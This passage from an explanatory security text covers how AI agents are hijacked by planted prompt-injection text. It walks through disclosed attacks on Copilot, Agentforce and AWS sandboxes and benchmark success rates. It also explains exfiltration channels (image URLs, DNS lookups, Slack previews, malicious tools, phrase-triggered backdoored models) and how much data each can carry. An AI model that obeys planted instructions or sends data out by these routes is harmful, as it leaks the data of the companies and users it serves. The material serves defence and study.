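Reddy and Gujral suggest tagging outside text and telling the model never to obey commands inside the tags. This may help, but it relies on the same model that failed to separate instructions from data. They also propose never putting outside mail in the same prompt as internal documents. This would be much more dependable, but it would also prevent useful work. For example, a salesman who asks what Tarn Scales has agreed with a customer needs both the customer's emails and the internal contract file.

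According to Reddy and Gujral, EchoLeak was the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from a production AI system. Willison lists demonstrations against ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and others from April 2023 onwards, so the claim probably holds only for zero-click attacks. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after it was reported, and Aim Labs published it on 11 June. Microsoft said customers did not need to act and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw.

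### ReLeak: the same product a year later

Cato Networks bought Aim Security, the company behind Aim Labs, in September 2025. On 3 December 2026 the same research team, now Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each again began with an email that the victim never had to open, and that Copilot fetched while answering an ordinary question. The attacks differed in how the data got out:

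| Flaw | How the data left | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-78501 | Code that Copilot ran sent the data straight to an outside server | 17 September |
| CVE-2026-124132 | Copilot saved a document containing the data in a link, and Microsoft's servers contacted the link while processing the file | 11 November |
| CVE-2026-124115 | The browser loaded an image from Copilot's answer, and Microsoft's Bing service passed the request to the attacker | 15 November |

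The code attack broke a guarantee in Microsoft's documentation that the sandboxes, or isolated environments, where Copilot runs Python have no incoming or outgoing network traffic. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the severity score for this flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6 out of 10 on review. Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, Microsoft's tools for building custom agents, offer the same code feature, but nobody has confirmed that they had the flaw.

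In the document attack, the data left after the conversation had ended. Antipov reports a delay of one to eight minutes in the researchers' tests, and it made no difference whether the employee opened the document. A company that inspected only Copilot's answers or the employee's browser traffic would have missed the leak because Microsoft's servers made the request.

The image attack most resembles EchoLeak. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams, but the attackers found that Bing, another Microsoft service, would also relay a request. SearchLeak, a Copilot attack that The Next Web covered in June 2026, had already used a similar channel, though it needed one click. The Teams fix removed one relay but left the general problem that a trusted service will contact an untrusted server on someone else's behalf.

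Two earlier failures also recurred. Outside email still entered the same context as company files, and Microsoft's protections against injected prompts missed all three attacks. The sandbox and document routes show how new features add new ways for data to leave. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes Cato's judgement that "too little progress has been made".

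Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Counting from the later date, Microsoft took at least 83 days to fix each of the document and image attacks. It fixed the sandbox flaw between 28 and 50 days after Cato reported it. Cato said it knew of no affected customers and no real attacks. Microsoft made all the repairs on its own servers and said in its advisory that customers don't have to do anything. Customers therefore could not install a fix sooner or check the repair directly.

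The researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. An attacker could do the same. If automated attempts take little effort, a defence that stops most of them gives less protection than its success rate suggests.

### How often models follow planted text

The three successful ReLeak attacks show that planted text can still work, but not how often a model resists it. Benchmarks can estimate that rate, although their results depend heavily on which attacks they include.

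*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests eight models on 215 office tasks across 24 simulated services, including Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. In each test, the user makes an ordinary request, and the attacker controls only some of the text the agent reads while carrying it out. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the planted text and gets up to five attempts, using the verdict on each failed attempt to revise the next. The attacks exploit gaps in the user's request. For example, if the user asks the agent to email a summary to the account owner but gives no address, the planted text supplies the attacker's address.

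Attacks succeeded at least partly in 32.1% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model. The rates were 63.7% to 72.6% for three versions of GPT-5.4, 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 78.6% to 81.4% for three Gemini models. Sonnet and Haiku have the same developer but very different rates, which suggests that resistance depends more on the particular model and its training than on the developer.

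These rates are upper limits because Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate tasks and kept only those in which an attack had already worked, at least partly, on Haiku. They consider the ranking of the models more reliable than the rates themselves, but the selection also puts Haiku at a disadvantage in the ranking. All eight models now have successors.

AgentRedBench counts some attacks as successful even when they don't steal data. Some place a harmful link in the agent's answer, but the user would still have to click it. Others insert the attacker's words into a message that goes to the right person. Only about a fifth of the tasks test whether the agent sends a message to the wrong recipient, the outcome closest to exfiltration.

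The researchers also tested planted instructions for an agent to exceed an explicit limit, such as a limit to updating only one field of a record. These instructions worked in at most 2% of cases for every model. An employee can therefore get some protection by stating exactly what the agent may change and who should receive the result. But in EchoLeak, the employee had asked only for information and had no reason to add a limit on images.

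### A filter for planted text

Dingeto and Leeney then trained AgentRedGuard, a small classifier that reads each tool result before the agent does. Four existing open-source filters did badly on the same material, mostly because their developers had trained them on chat conversations. The best of them caught 9.8% of attacks and flagged 13.6% of harmless results. AgentRedGuard caught 99.2% of 133 attacks on services absent from its training data, and flagged none of 110 realistic harmless results. It took about 39 milliseconds per result.

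The filter caught a smaller share of attacks when a different model wrote them, stopping 85.5% of those by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% of those by Gemini 3 Flash. For attacks that had previously succeeded at least once, turning the filter on cut the success rate from 85.7–87.9%, depending on the target model, to about 11%.

That is a large reduction for a control that takes few resources to run, but the researchers replayed attacks written without the filter in mind. AgentRedGuard partly relies on recurring features such as official-looking audit notes, and an attacker who could test against the filter might learn to avoid those features. Defences against prompt injection have a poor record once attackers adapt to them. Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne, which sells connections between agents and business software, so an independent test would be useful.

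### Results for newer models

*FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, covers 22 models, including several of the strongest now available. PromptArmor took long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, from an existing collection called GDPval and added attacks modelled on ones its staff had found in real products. The attacks' goals include data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes. The table gives results for some of the models, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval.

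| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

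Models have improved, as the objection to Willison's argument predicts. The rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3. A company that changes models to save money could also see its rate rise from a few per cent to 50% without changing anything else in its system.

PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, and it promotes the benchmark partly on its high success rates against leading models. The rates combine several kinds of harm, so they don't show how often an agent would leak data. PromptArmor also ran every model at medium reasoning effort, and a different setting might change the results. The margins of error for neighbouring models overlap, so small differences in rank are unreliable.

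AI companies publish their own figures, which are difficult to compare. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one in 35 indirect injections worked. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published by a German IT company, gives failure rates for indirect injection of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. FrontierBreach ranks these two models in the opposite order, but its margins of error are too wide to show which is better. Buyers should be wary of choosing between leading models on a single score.

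Companies also differ in which prompt-injection results they publish. The news site VentureBeat compared documents from mid-2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing), some of them after repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for connectors against known attacks, and Google published no prompt-injection figure for its Gemini 3 models.

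### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts matter because an outsider can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With FrontierBreach's lowest rate, 2.4%, thirty attempts would give 1 − 0.976³⁰ ≈ 52%. Real attempts are not independent, though, because a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist the next. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, on coding tasks:

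| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but greatly overstates the risk for a hundred. Some tasks apparently resisted every version the attacker tried. Even so, the measured success rate after a hundred attempts was more than thirteen times the rate after one, so a single-attempt score is a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. The setting can also matter a lot. When the same model controlled a computer with extended reasoning switched on, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

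The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if it caused a harmful action and also hid it from the user, which is a stricter test than most. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants kept finding new successful attacks at a roughly steady rate until the competition ended.

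### A perfect score and a counterexample

The best evidence for the objection comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its auto mode runs many actions without asking the user, and a separate check blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it on 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. An Anthropic employee suggested that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

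If *n* independent trials produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, by a common rule of thumb. For 720 trials that is 0.4%. But the trials repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so for new scenarios of the same kind the upper limit is closer to 3/72, or 4.2%. Neither figure covers kinds of attack that the test left out. Willison gives the example of a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to run what looks like a routine set-up step, and he couldn't see how auto mode would recognise it.

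Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger took control of Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs against Opus 5 in auto mode, and that two versions of another attack succeeded in three and four of five. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a careful test in which no attack succeeds can still miss one that works more often than not.

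Better models are therefore less likely to follow planted instructions, but they still can. An attack that would have worked on most models in 2025 may now need many attempts or an unusual idea. This protects a company reasonably well against a casual attacker who sends the same message to thousands of inboxes, but much less well against someone who wants that company's data in particular and can rehearse on a copy of the product.

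### Criminal interest

Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that some criminals were developing tools for planting instructions aimed at AI agents. This shows interest in the technique, but not that any thefts have succeeded. In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way, and he expected that companies might not take the risk seriously until somebody did.

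No victims are known, which is somewhat reassuring, but a successful theft could be hard to notice. EchoLeak left at most a broken image on the screen, and in ReLeak's document attack, Microsoft's servers sent the data out after the employee had finished. To investigate, a company needs a record of what the agent read and of every outside address that the agent, or a service acting for it, contacted.

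Willison advises removing one of the three capabilities, and he thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. At Tarn Scales, the assistant could still read strangers' emails and look up customers' discounts, but it could no longer load outside images, make unrestricted web requests or send messages without approval. A sender whose email fooled the model would then have far fewer ways to receive the discount data.

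## Outbound channels, and how selection and compression fit data through them

The stranger who planted instructions in the Tarn Scales sales inbox still needs a way to receive the discount data. Email is the obvious route, but an agent can also send data without writing a message, because the software around it contacts other computers automatically. An outbound channel is any action of the agent or its interface that can carry data outside the company. Where the company can block a channel depends largely on what triggers it.

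| Channel | What triggers it | What makes the request |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered image | The chat window displays the agent's answer | The employee's browser |
| Link | The employee clicks | The employee's browser |
| Link preview | A link appears in a chat program such as Slack | The chat program's server |
| Domain-name lookup | Any program tries to reach a named site, even if the connection then fails | A chain of name servers |
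| Fetch by a trusted server | A permitted service receives an address to open | That service |
| Code sandbox | The agent runs code that contacts the network | The sandbox |
| Tool call | The agent uses a tool that an outsider wrote or runs | The agent's software, or the tool itself |

Most of these channels carry the data in a web address, as EchoLeak did. If the assistant tries to display an image from an address ending in "discount-18-percent", the site's owner can read the discount in the server's log, even if no such image exists.

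### An expired domain on the allowlist

Salesforce sells customer databases, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work with them. Many of its customers use Web-to-Lead, a public web form that puts enquiries from strangers straight into the database. In an attack called ForcedLeak, researchers at the security company Noma typed instructions into the form's description field. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the enquiry, the agent collected other people's email addresses from the database and put them into an image URL.

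Salesforce's content security policy should have stopped the browser from loading the image, but it still allowed a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired (Willison, 2025). The Hacker News reports that the domain was on sale for as little as $5. The researchers registered it, and the browser then sent them the data.

The browser applied the policy correctly, but the allowlist identified domains by name, and a domain name can change owner. Someone has to keep checking that the company still controls each domain on the list, and this tedious work is easy to overlook.

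Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain and, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, began enforcing a control called Trusted URLs on 8 September. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that before the Salesforce web app displays an agent's answer, software replaces every address that is not on the customer's list with a placeholder. This removes outside images, links a user might click, and addresses hidden in page styling.

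PromptArmor advises customers not to allow whole families of domains where strangers can post content, and to block images even from trusted domains unless they need them. It also notes that the control covers only what the agent displays in that app. If the agent can call a tool that sends messages, the company needs a separate control for that tool.

### A trusted service that fetches for others

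A permitted domain can be a problem even when its owner is honest. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used Microsoft's Bing as a relay. The attacker put instructions in the search-terms part of a link to a genuine Microsoft address. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot followed the instructions, searched the mailbox and wrote the title of an email into an image address.

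Microsoft had two protections against this. One converted the answer to plain text so that the browser would not load any image in it. But the conversion ran only once the answer was complete, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then.

The other protection was a content security policy that stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's site but allowed Bing. When Bing searches for pictures similar to one at a given address, its server fetches that picture. The image address therefore pointed to Bing and contained the attacker's address. When the browser contacted Bing, Bing's server sent a request to the attacker's site, which the policy could not block because it applied only to the browser's requests.

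Varonis recommends treating any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible channel, and sanitizing an answer before the browser displays any of it. The second recommendation takes only ordinary programming, but the first is harder to follow because large services have many features that fetch addresses, such as translation, previews and document conversion, and a customer may not know about all of them. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of real attacks, but one of the ReLeak attacks later used Bing as a relay again.

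### Name lookups and previews that link redaction missed

Researchers published a way around Salesforce's Trusted URLs control about a year after its introduction. During that year, Capsule Security found another way to take data out of Agentforce, through a public form, and a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches.

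In September 2026 Zenity Labs disclosed SalesBleed, which also started with the Web-to-Lead form. The planted text told the agent to fetch company names and deal sizes from the accounts table and send them out. Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the Trusted URLs check mishandled certain domain endings and special character sequences, so some untrusted addresses passed.

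Published accounts give different but compatible descriptions of how the data then left. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, says it went through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Antipov describes an image request and a Slack preview, as does 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*. A browser has to look up a site's name through DNS before it can request an image from that site.

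That lookup can carry data by itself. If an attacker owns example.com, a lookup of "acme-90000.example.com" reaches the attacker's name server. The attacker learns that Acme's deal is worth 90,000 even if the browser never loads anything. Antipov reports that Agentforce could display a message saying it had blocked the content when the data had already leaked. Either a lookup that ran before the block or a late check like the one in SearchLeak would explain this.

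The Slack route needed no browser. Slack fetches any posted link to show a title and picture, so the data left as soon as the link appeared in a message. Willison (2024) had warned about this two years earlier and credited Johann Rehberger with pointing out that an app can switch off previews for the messages it posts. Switching them off is an easy precaution for any agent that writes to a chat program.

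Text planted in a database can also take effect later. The malicious enquiry stayed in the table, so its instructions could take effect each time a new request involved it. Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June, and Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August. 三村 found no public evidence of real attacks.

### A sandbox that still allowed lookups

Agents often write and run short programs, for example to calculate totals from a spreadsheet. AWS offers a service for this, AgentCore Code Interpreter, and advertised its Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026) tested the claim by running a command that tried to contact an outside server. The connection appeared to fail, but the lookup of the server's name had reached the researchers' machine.

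The researchers turned this into a two-way connection. The sandbox sent data out in the domain names it looked up, and the attacker's name server returned commands disguised as IP addresses. Through it, the researchers read test files containing customer details, passwords for software services and revenue figures.

An attacker must first get code running in the sandbox. BeyondTrust did this with instructions planted in a spreadsheet, and notes that an attacker could also tamper with one of the more than 270 third-party packages included in the service. The code can then read whatever the customer's permissions allow. The default role in AWS's starter kit could read every file store and stored secret in the account, far more than a spreadsheet calculation needs. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage even with the channel open.

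AWS explained that the sandbox needed name lookups to reach Amazon S3, its file storage service. Its response took several turns:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the flaw |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a fix, which it has withdrawn by 17 November |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decides to change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
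| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the channel |

*Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team, described the same bypass in the month between publication and the repair. For more than seven months after the first report, a customer who trusted the original description would have been wrong about what the sandbox could do. Simonovich reported the ReLeak attack, which showed that a similar promise about Copilot's Python sandbox was also false. A company that depends on a closed sandbox should therefore test whether it allows lookups as well as connections.

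### When the tool is the recipient

An attacker who supplies one of the agent's tools does not need to send data out through an image or a lookup, because the agent sends data to its tools as part of its work. Many people install tools from public sites. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports over 20,000 tools on one such site and more than 934,000 on another.

A tool that runs on the user's computer usually has the same access to files as the agent, so it can read the agent's saved memory, its document collection and any passwords stored in files. But the tool can't see the current conversation unless the agent includes it in the request, so a malicious tool needs a way to make the agent do that.

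Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *ContextLeak* that a tool's name and description can make an agent both choose the tool and pass private context to it. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write such descriptions. The descriptions present the tool as a normal part of the agent's work and the context as something the tool needs to give correct results. Because they don't order the agent to disclose anything, a scanner looking for suspicious commands has little to find.

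Jia and colleagues obtained users' requests, conversation histories and lists of installed tools in this way. The attack still worked when the victim's agent ran on a different model from the one used in training. Restricting file access did not prevent the attack, because the agent supplied the information itself. Models trained to resist malicious tools resisted them better but became worse at choosing harmless ones.

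Code for malicious tools is cheap to produce. Hu and colleagues used language models to write tools with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as copying files to an outside server, at an average cost of 1.3 to 3.3 cents per working tool. They made 1,300 purely malicious tools and hid harmful functions in 5,727 real ones. Existing scanners, including VirusTotal and products designed for agent tools, missed many of them and flagged many harmless tools. This may be because many legitimate tools also read files and contact a server.

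Neither study shows how common such tools are on public sites, but a company has little reason to let employees install whatever they find there. It can keep its own list of reviewed tools, pin their versions so that updates can't add unreviewed behaviour, and give each tool access only to the files and servers it needs. A weather tool, for example, needs to contact only a weather service. If that service is dishonest, the only protection is to send it less information.

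Someone who publishes a model for others to download can train it to behave normally until a certain phrase appears, and then to pass private data to a tool. Tests that don't include the phrase would not detect this. Limits on file and server access would still apply, because they don't depend on how the model behaves.

### Selection, summary and encoding

Slow channels used to limit data theft, because sending a whole database took a long time and most of its contents were worthless. An agent can use three operations to reduce the data before sending it.

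Selection keeps only the items that matter. A lossy summary keeps the meaning but loses some detail. Encoding, such as compression or encryption, changes the form of the data in a way the recipient can reverse. The assistant at Tarn Scales might select the complaints from one large customer, summarise them as "likely to leave over late deliveries", and encode that summary as letters and digits that fit in an address.

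Selection and compression are also part of the agent's ordinary work, so a company can't simply forbid them. For example, an employee who asks for the five most urgent complaints wants the agent to select and summarize.

Encoding has a strict limit when nothing may be lost. If a value has several possible outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

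Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that no lossless code can use fewer bits than this on average. Suppose that half the deals in a database are open, a quarter are won, an eighth are lost and an eighth are on hold. Then

*H* = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per deal

A code that gives the most common status the shortest label reaches this limit exactly, using 0 for open, 10 for won, 110 for lost and 111 for on hold. With this code, the statuses of 500 deals would take about 875 bits, or 110 bytes, compared with about 2,500 bytes as a list of words.

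A summary can be smaller than the entropy of the original data because the original doesn't have to be recoverable from it. The number of won deals, a whole number from 0 to 500, fits in 9 bits. It doesn't reveal which deals were won, but a competitor may want only the total.

What the recipient already knows also reduces the amount to send, which is another example of the mosaic effect. For instance, a rival who has a list of all 500 Tarn Scales customers might want to know which 20 have the largest deals. There are about 2.7 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 customers from 500. If all are equally likely beforehand, identifying the right one takes log₂(2.7 × 10³⁵) ≈ 118 bits, or 15 bytes.

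### How much fits through a lookup

A full domain name can have up to 253 characters, divided by dots into parts of at most 63. The attacker's domain and numbering to keep the pieces in order might use 65 of these characters, which leaves 188. A common encoding represents every 3 bytes with 4 characters, so a single lookup can carry about 188 × ¾ ≈ 140 bytes of data.

If each of the 500 customer records takes 40 bytes, the whole set is 20,000 bytes. At 140 bytes per lookup, sending it takes 143 lookups.

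| What leaves Tarn Scales | Size | Lookups |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 customer records | 20,000 bytes | 143 |
| Records of the 20 largest deals | 800 bytes | 6 |
| Which 20 customers have the largest deals, for someone with the customer list | 15 bytes | 1 |
| A six-digit security code | 20 bits | 1 |
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | 1 |

BeyondTrust's demonstration put less data in each lookup, at most 60 encoded characters (45 bytes), so the same customer records would take 445 lookups and the 20 largest deals would take 18. Web addresses hold much more. Most browsers and servers accept addresses of 2,000 characters, so the addresses of 14 images could carry all the customer records.

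A company that logs its DNS lookups might notice 143 long, random-looking names under a domain that no employee has visited before. It could miss six, and it would have little chance of noticing one. Selection therefore speeds up a leak and removes much of the evidence.

### Does a cap on output cap the loss?

A cap on how much data an agent can send out limits how much information leaves, though less data does not always mean less harm. With *n* bits, a sender can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, however clever the encoding.

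A small leak can do more harm than a large one. SearchLeak took the titles of emails, which often contain one-time security codes. A six-digit code is only about 20 bits, but it can help an intruder get into an account that holds gigabytes. If a customer negotiating with Tarn Scales learns whether it would accept a 25% discount, that single bit may cost the company more than leaking the other 499 records would.

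Caps do work against bulk copying. At 200 bytes a day, copying all 20,000 bytes would take 100 days, which gives the company time to notice. A summary isn't enough for a criminal who wants to sell a complete customer list. A tight cap also forces an attacker to rely on the agent to judge what is valuable. The agent may choose badly or make things up, and the attacker has no full copy to check against.

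To achieve this, a cap has to cover every channel and add up the use of each one over time. Tarn Scales could limit the length of outgoing emails and still lose the records through lookups that nobody counts. The cap also shouldn't apply to answers that stay inside the company, which often need to be long. No useful cap is low enough to stop a security code, so it is better to keep the agent from reading the messages that contain such codes.

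### Criminals who use agents to sort stolen data

Some evidence suggests that criminals value an agent's ability to select data. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped decide which data to take and analysed the stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim might pay. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

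*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group directed Claude Code at roughly 30 targets and broke into a small number of them. The agent sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value with little human help, but it sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

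In both cases the attackers ran the agent themselves, during or after a break-in. The reports do not show that anyone has hijacked a company's own assistant and made it sort data before sending it. They come from the company whose product the criminals misused. That company could see the agent's activity in detail, but outsiders can't examine the same records. Still, a single criminal can now delegate sorting that used to take a team of analysts, and models have become much more capable since 2025, so it would be unwise to count on the volume of stolen material overwhelming an attacker.

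### Why pattern matching misses a paraphrase

DLP software can recognise a card number by its length and check digit, and can recognise a copied document by comparing stretches of its text with a stored fingerprint.

Neither method catches a reworded fact. Suppose the assistant at Tarn Scales writes to another supplier that "about one in eight of our current sensors turned out to be bad". The sentence contains no number in digits, no company name and no run of words from the test report, yet it discloses the failure rate of Orrin's sensors. Selection can defeat a rule that reacts only when a message contains, say, ten or more customer records. Encoding can hide even exact copies, unless the scanner can decode them.

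Salesforce offers an earlier control that, according to PromptArmor, can replace names, email addresses, card numbers and certain other details with placeholders before the text reaches the model. The model can't encode or paraphrase a card number it never received. Masking by pattern would still miss the failure rate, for the same reason that DLP does. Customers can also mask whole database fields by sensitivity, but an agent that can't see deal sizes can't tell a sales manager which deals are largest.

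The alternative is to compare meanings by measuring how close the embedding of each outgoing message is to the embeddings of protected passages. The sentence about one in eight sensors should be close to the passage in the test report. But so should a harmless enquiry about the price of force sensors, because similarity reflects a text's subject more than what it reveals.

False alarms would therefore be the main drawback. Suppose the company's agents send 10,000 messages a week, of which ten leak something, and the software catches 90% of leaks while flagging 1% of harmless messages. It would raise nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve would be a real leak. That rate may be acceptable for a few very sensitive projects, but not for everything the company prefers to keep private.

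A second language model could read each flagged message and judge whether it discloses a protected fact, which should reduce false alarms. This takes longer and costs more, and an attacker may have influenced the text the second model reads. The comparison also needs a collection of embeddings of the company's most secret documents, which the company must protect. It doesn't work on encrypted text or on a bare "yes", whose meaning depends on a question the scanner doesn't have. This kind of outbound filter is most useful against careless agents, like the one that told a search company about Orrin, because they make no effort to hide what they send.

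### Which outbound controls hold

The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Zenity, the company behind SalesBleed, distinguishes between soft and hard boundaries. Soft boundaries, such as extra training, statistical filters and instructions to the model, are meant to make bad behaviour less likely. Hard boundaries make certain actions technically impossible, and Zenity's examples include blocking image addresses in Copilot and checking addresses in ChatGPT.

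The distinction is useful, but SalesBleed itself got past a hard boundary because a program misread some addresses. But programmers could find and repair the exact fault, as they could with EchoLeak's link filter.

Blocking outside images in the chat window is probably the best trade-off between security and convenience. It closes the channel that ForcedLeak and SearchLeak used, whatever the model writes, and employees lose little more than some logos and illustrations. The block must take effect before the browser displays any part of the answer and must also cover everything else that loads automatically. The company can keep ordinary links if it accepts the risk that someone will click one containing customer data, which few people would notice in a long address.

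An allowlist suits an agent with a narrow job. If the agent needs only three outside services, the company can check who owns them and whether they fetch addresses for others. An agent that researches suppliers on the open web can't work from such a short list, so a vendor can instead check each address before the agent opens it. One possible rule is to open an address automatically only if it already appears in a public web index, since an address newly built to contain a stolen password would not be there.

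Such a link check greatly reduces what each request can carry, but the choice of page still conveys information. An agent that opens one of 32 existing pages conveys log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so four choices would be enough for a six-digit code. An attacker would have to control or observe the pages, and copying a whole database this way would be too slow to be practical.

Sandboxes can be closed properly. BeyondTrust advises AWS customers with sensitive data to use a private network mode in which they control all traffic, including a firewall for name lookups. This mode takes more configuration than the simple Sandbox mode, and a mistake could leave a customer with less protection than expected. Giving the code only the files for the current task is easier, and it limits the loss if the network settings are wrong.

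A person still needs to approve actions that no fixed rule can judge, such as an email to a new customer. Zenity showed that Agentforce could post phishing messages in company discussions without asking anyone or making clear who had started the action. After SalesBleed, Salesforce began asking users by default before an agent takes risky actions in Slack.

The approval prompt has to appear before any data leaves. Antipov mentions a flaw in the coding tool Kiro that let working data reach an attacker's server before the user pressed the approval button. The user also needs to see the actual recipient and the full text in readable form. Nobody can judge a long string of encoded characters, so the sensible default is to refuse to send it.

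Approval works best when it is rare. If the software at Tarn Scales sends standard replies to known customers automatically and requires approval only for new recipients, attachments or text drawn from restricted files, the sales manager sees perhaps three requests a day and has time to read them. A reply that reveals one discount to an existing customer could still be sent without approval, because both the recipient and the message would look normal.

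## What a stored embedding reveals, and how to protect it

A thief who copies a vector store can read any chunk text it holds. Some companies therefore keep the text on their own servers and send only the embeddings to a hosting service, believing that a list of numbers reveals nothing.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) describe this belief as common. They warn that if a company deletes text, perhaps to comply with data-minimisation rules, but keeps the embeddings, the text may still be recoverable. The embeddings that Chakraborttii and colleagues found on disk after deletion pose the same risk.

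### Guess, embed, compare and correct

An attacker with a stolen embedding *e* wants the text whose own embedding comes closest to it:

x̂ = arg max cos(φ(*x*), *e*)

Here φ is the embedding model, and "arg max" means the text *x* that gives the highest similarity. Trying every text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴³ possible texts of 32 tokens.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, replaced that search with a method called vec2text, which improves a guess step by step:

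1. A model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings turns the stolen embedding into a first guess.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model.
3. The attacker compares the result with the stolen embedding.
4. A second model takes the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a better guess.
5. The attacker repeats the last three steps until the similarity stops rising.

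In one of their examples, the hidden text is a sentence about the birth and work of a German glass artist. The attack took four rounds:

| Round | Similarity | Birth date in the guess | Birthplace in the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen |

The third guess was missing only a comma. Two different texts rarely have the same embedding, so an attacker whose guess has a similarity of 1 can infer that it is right without seeing the original.

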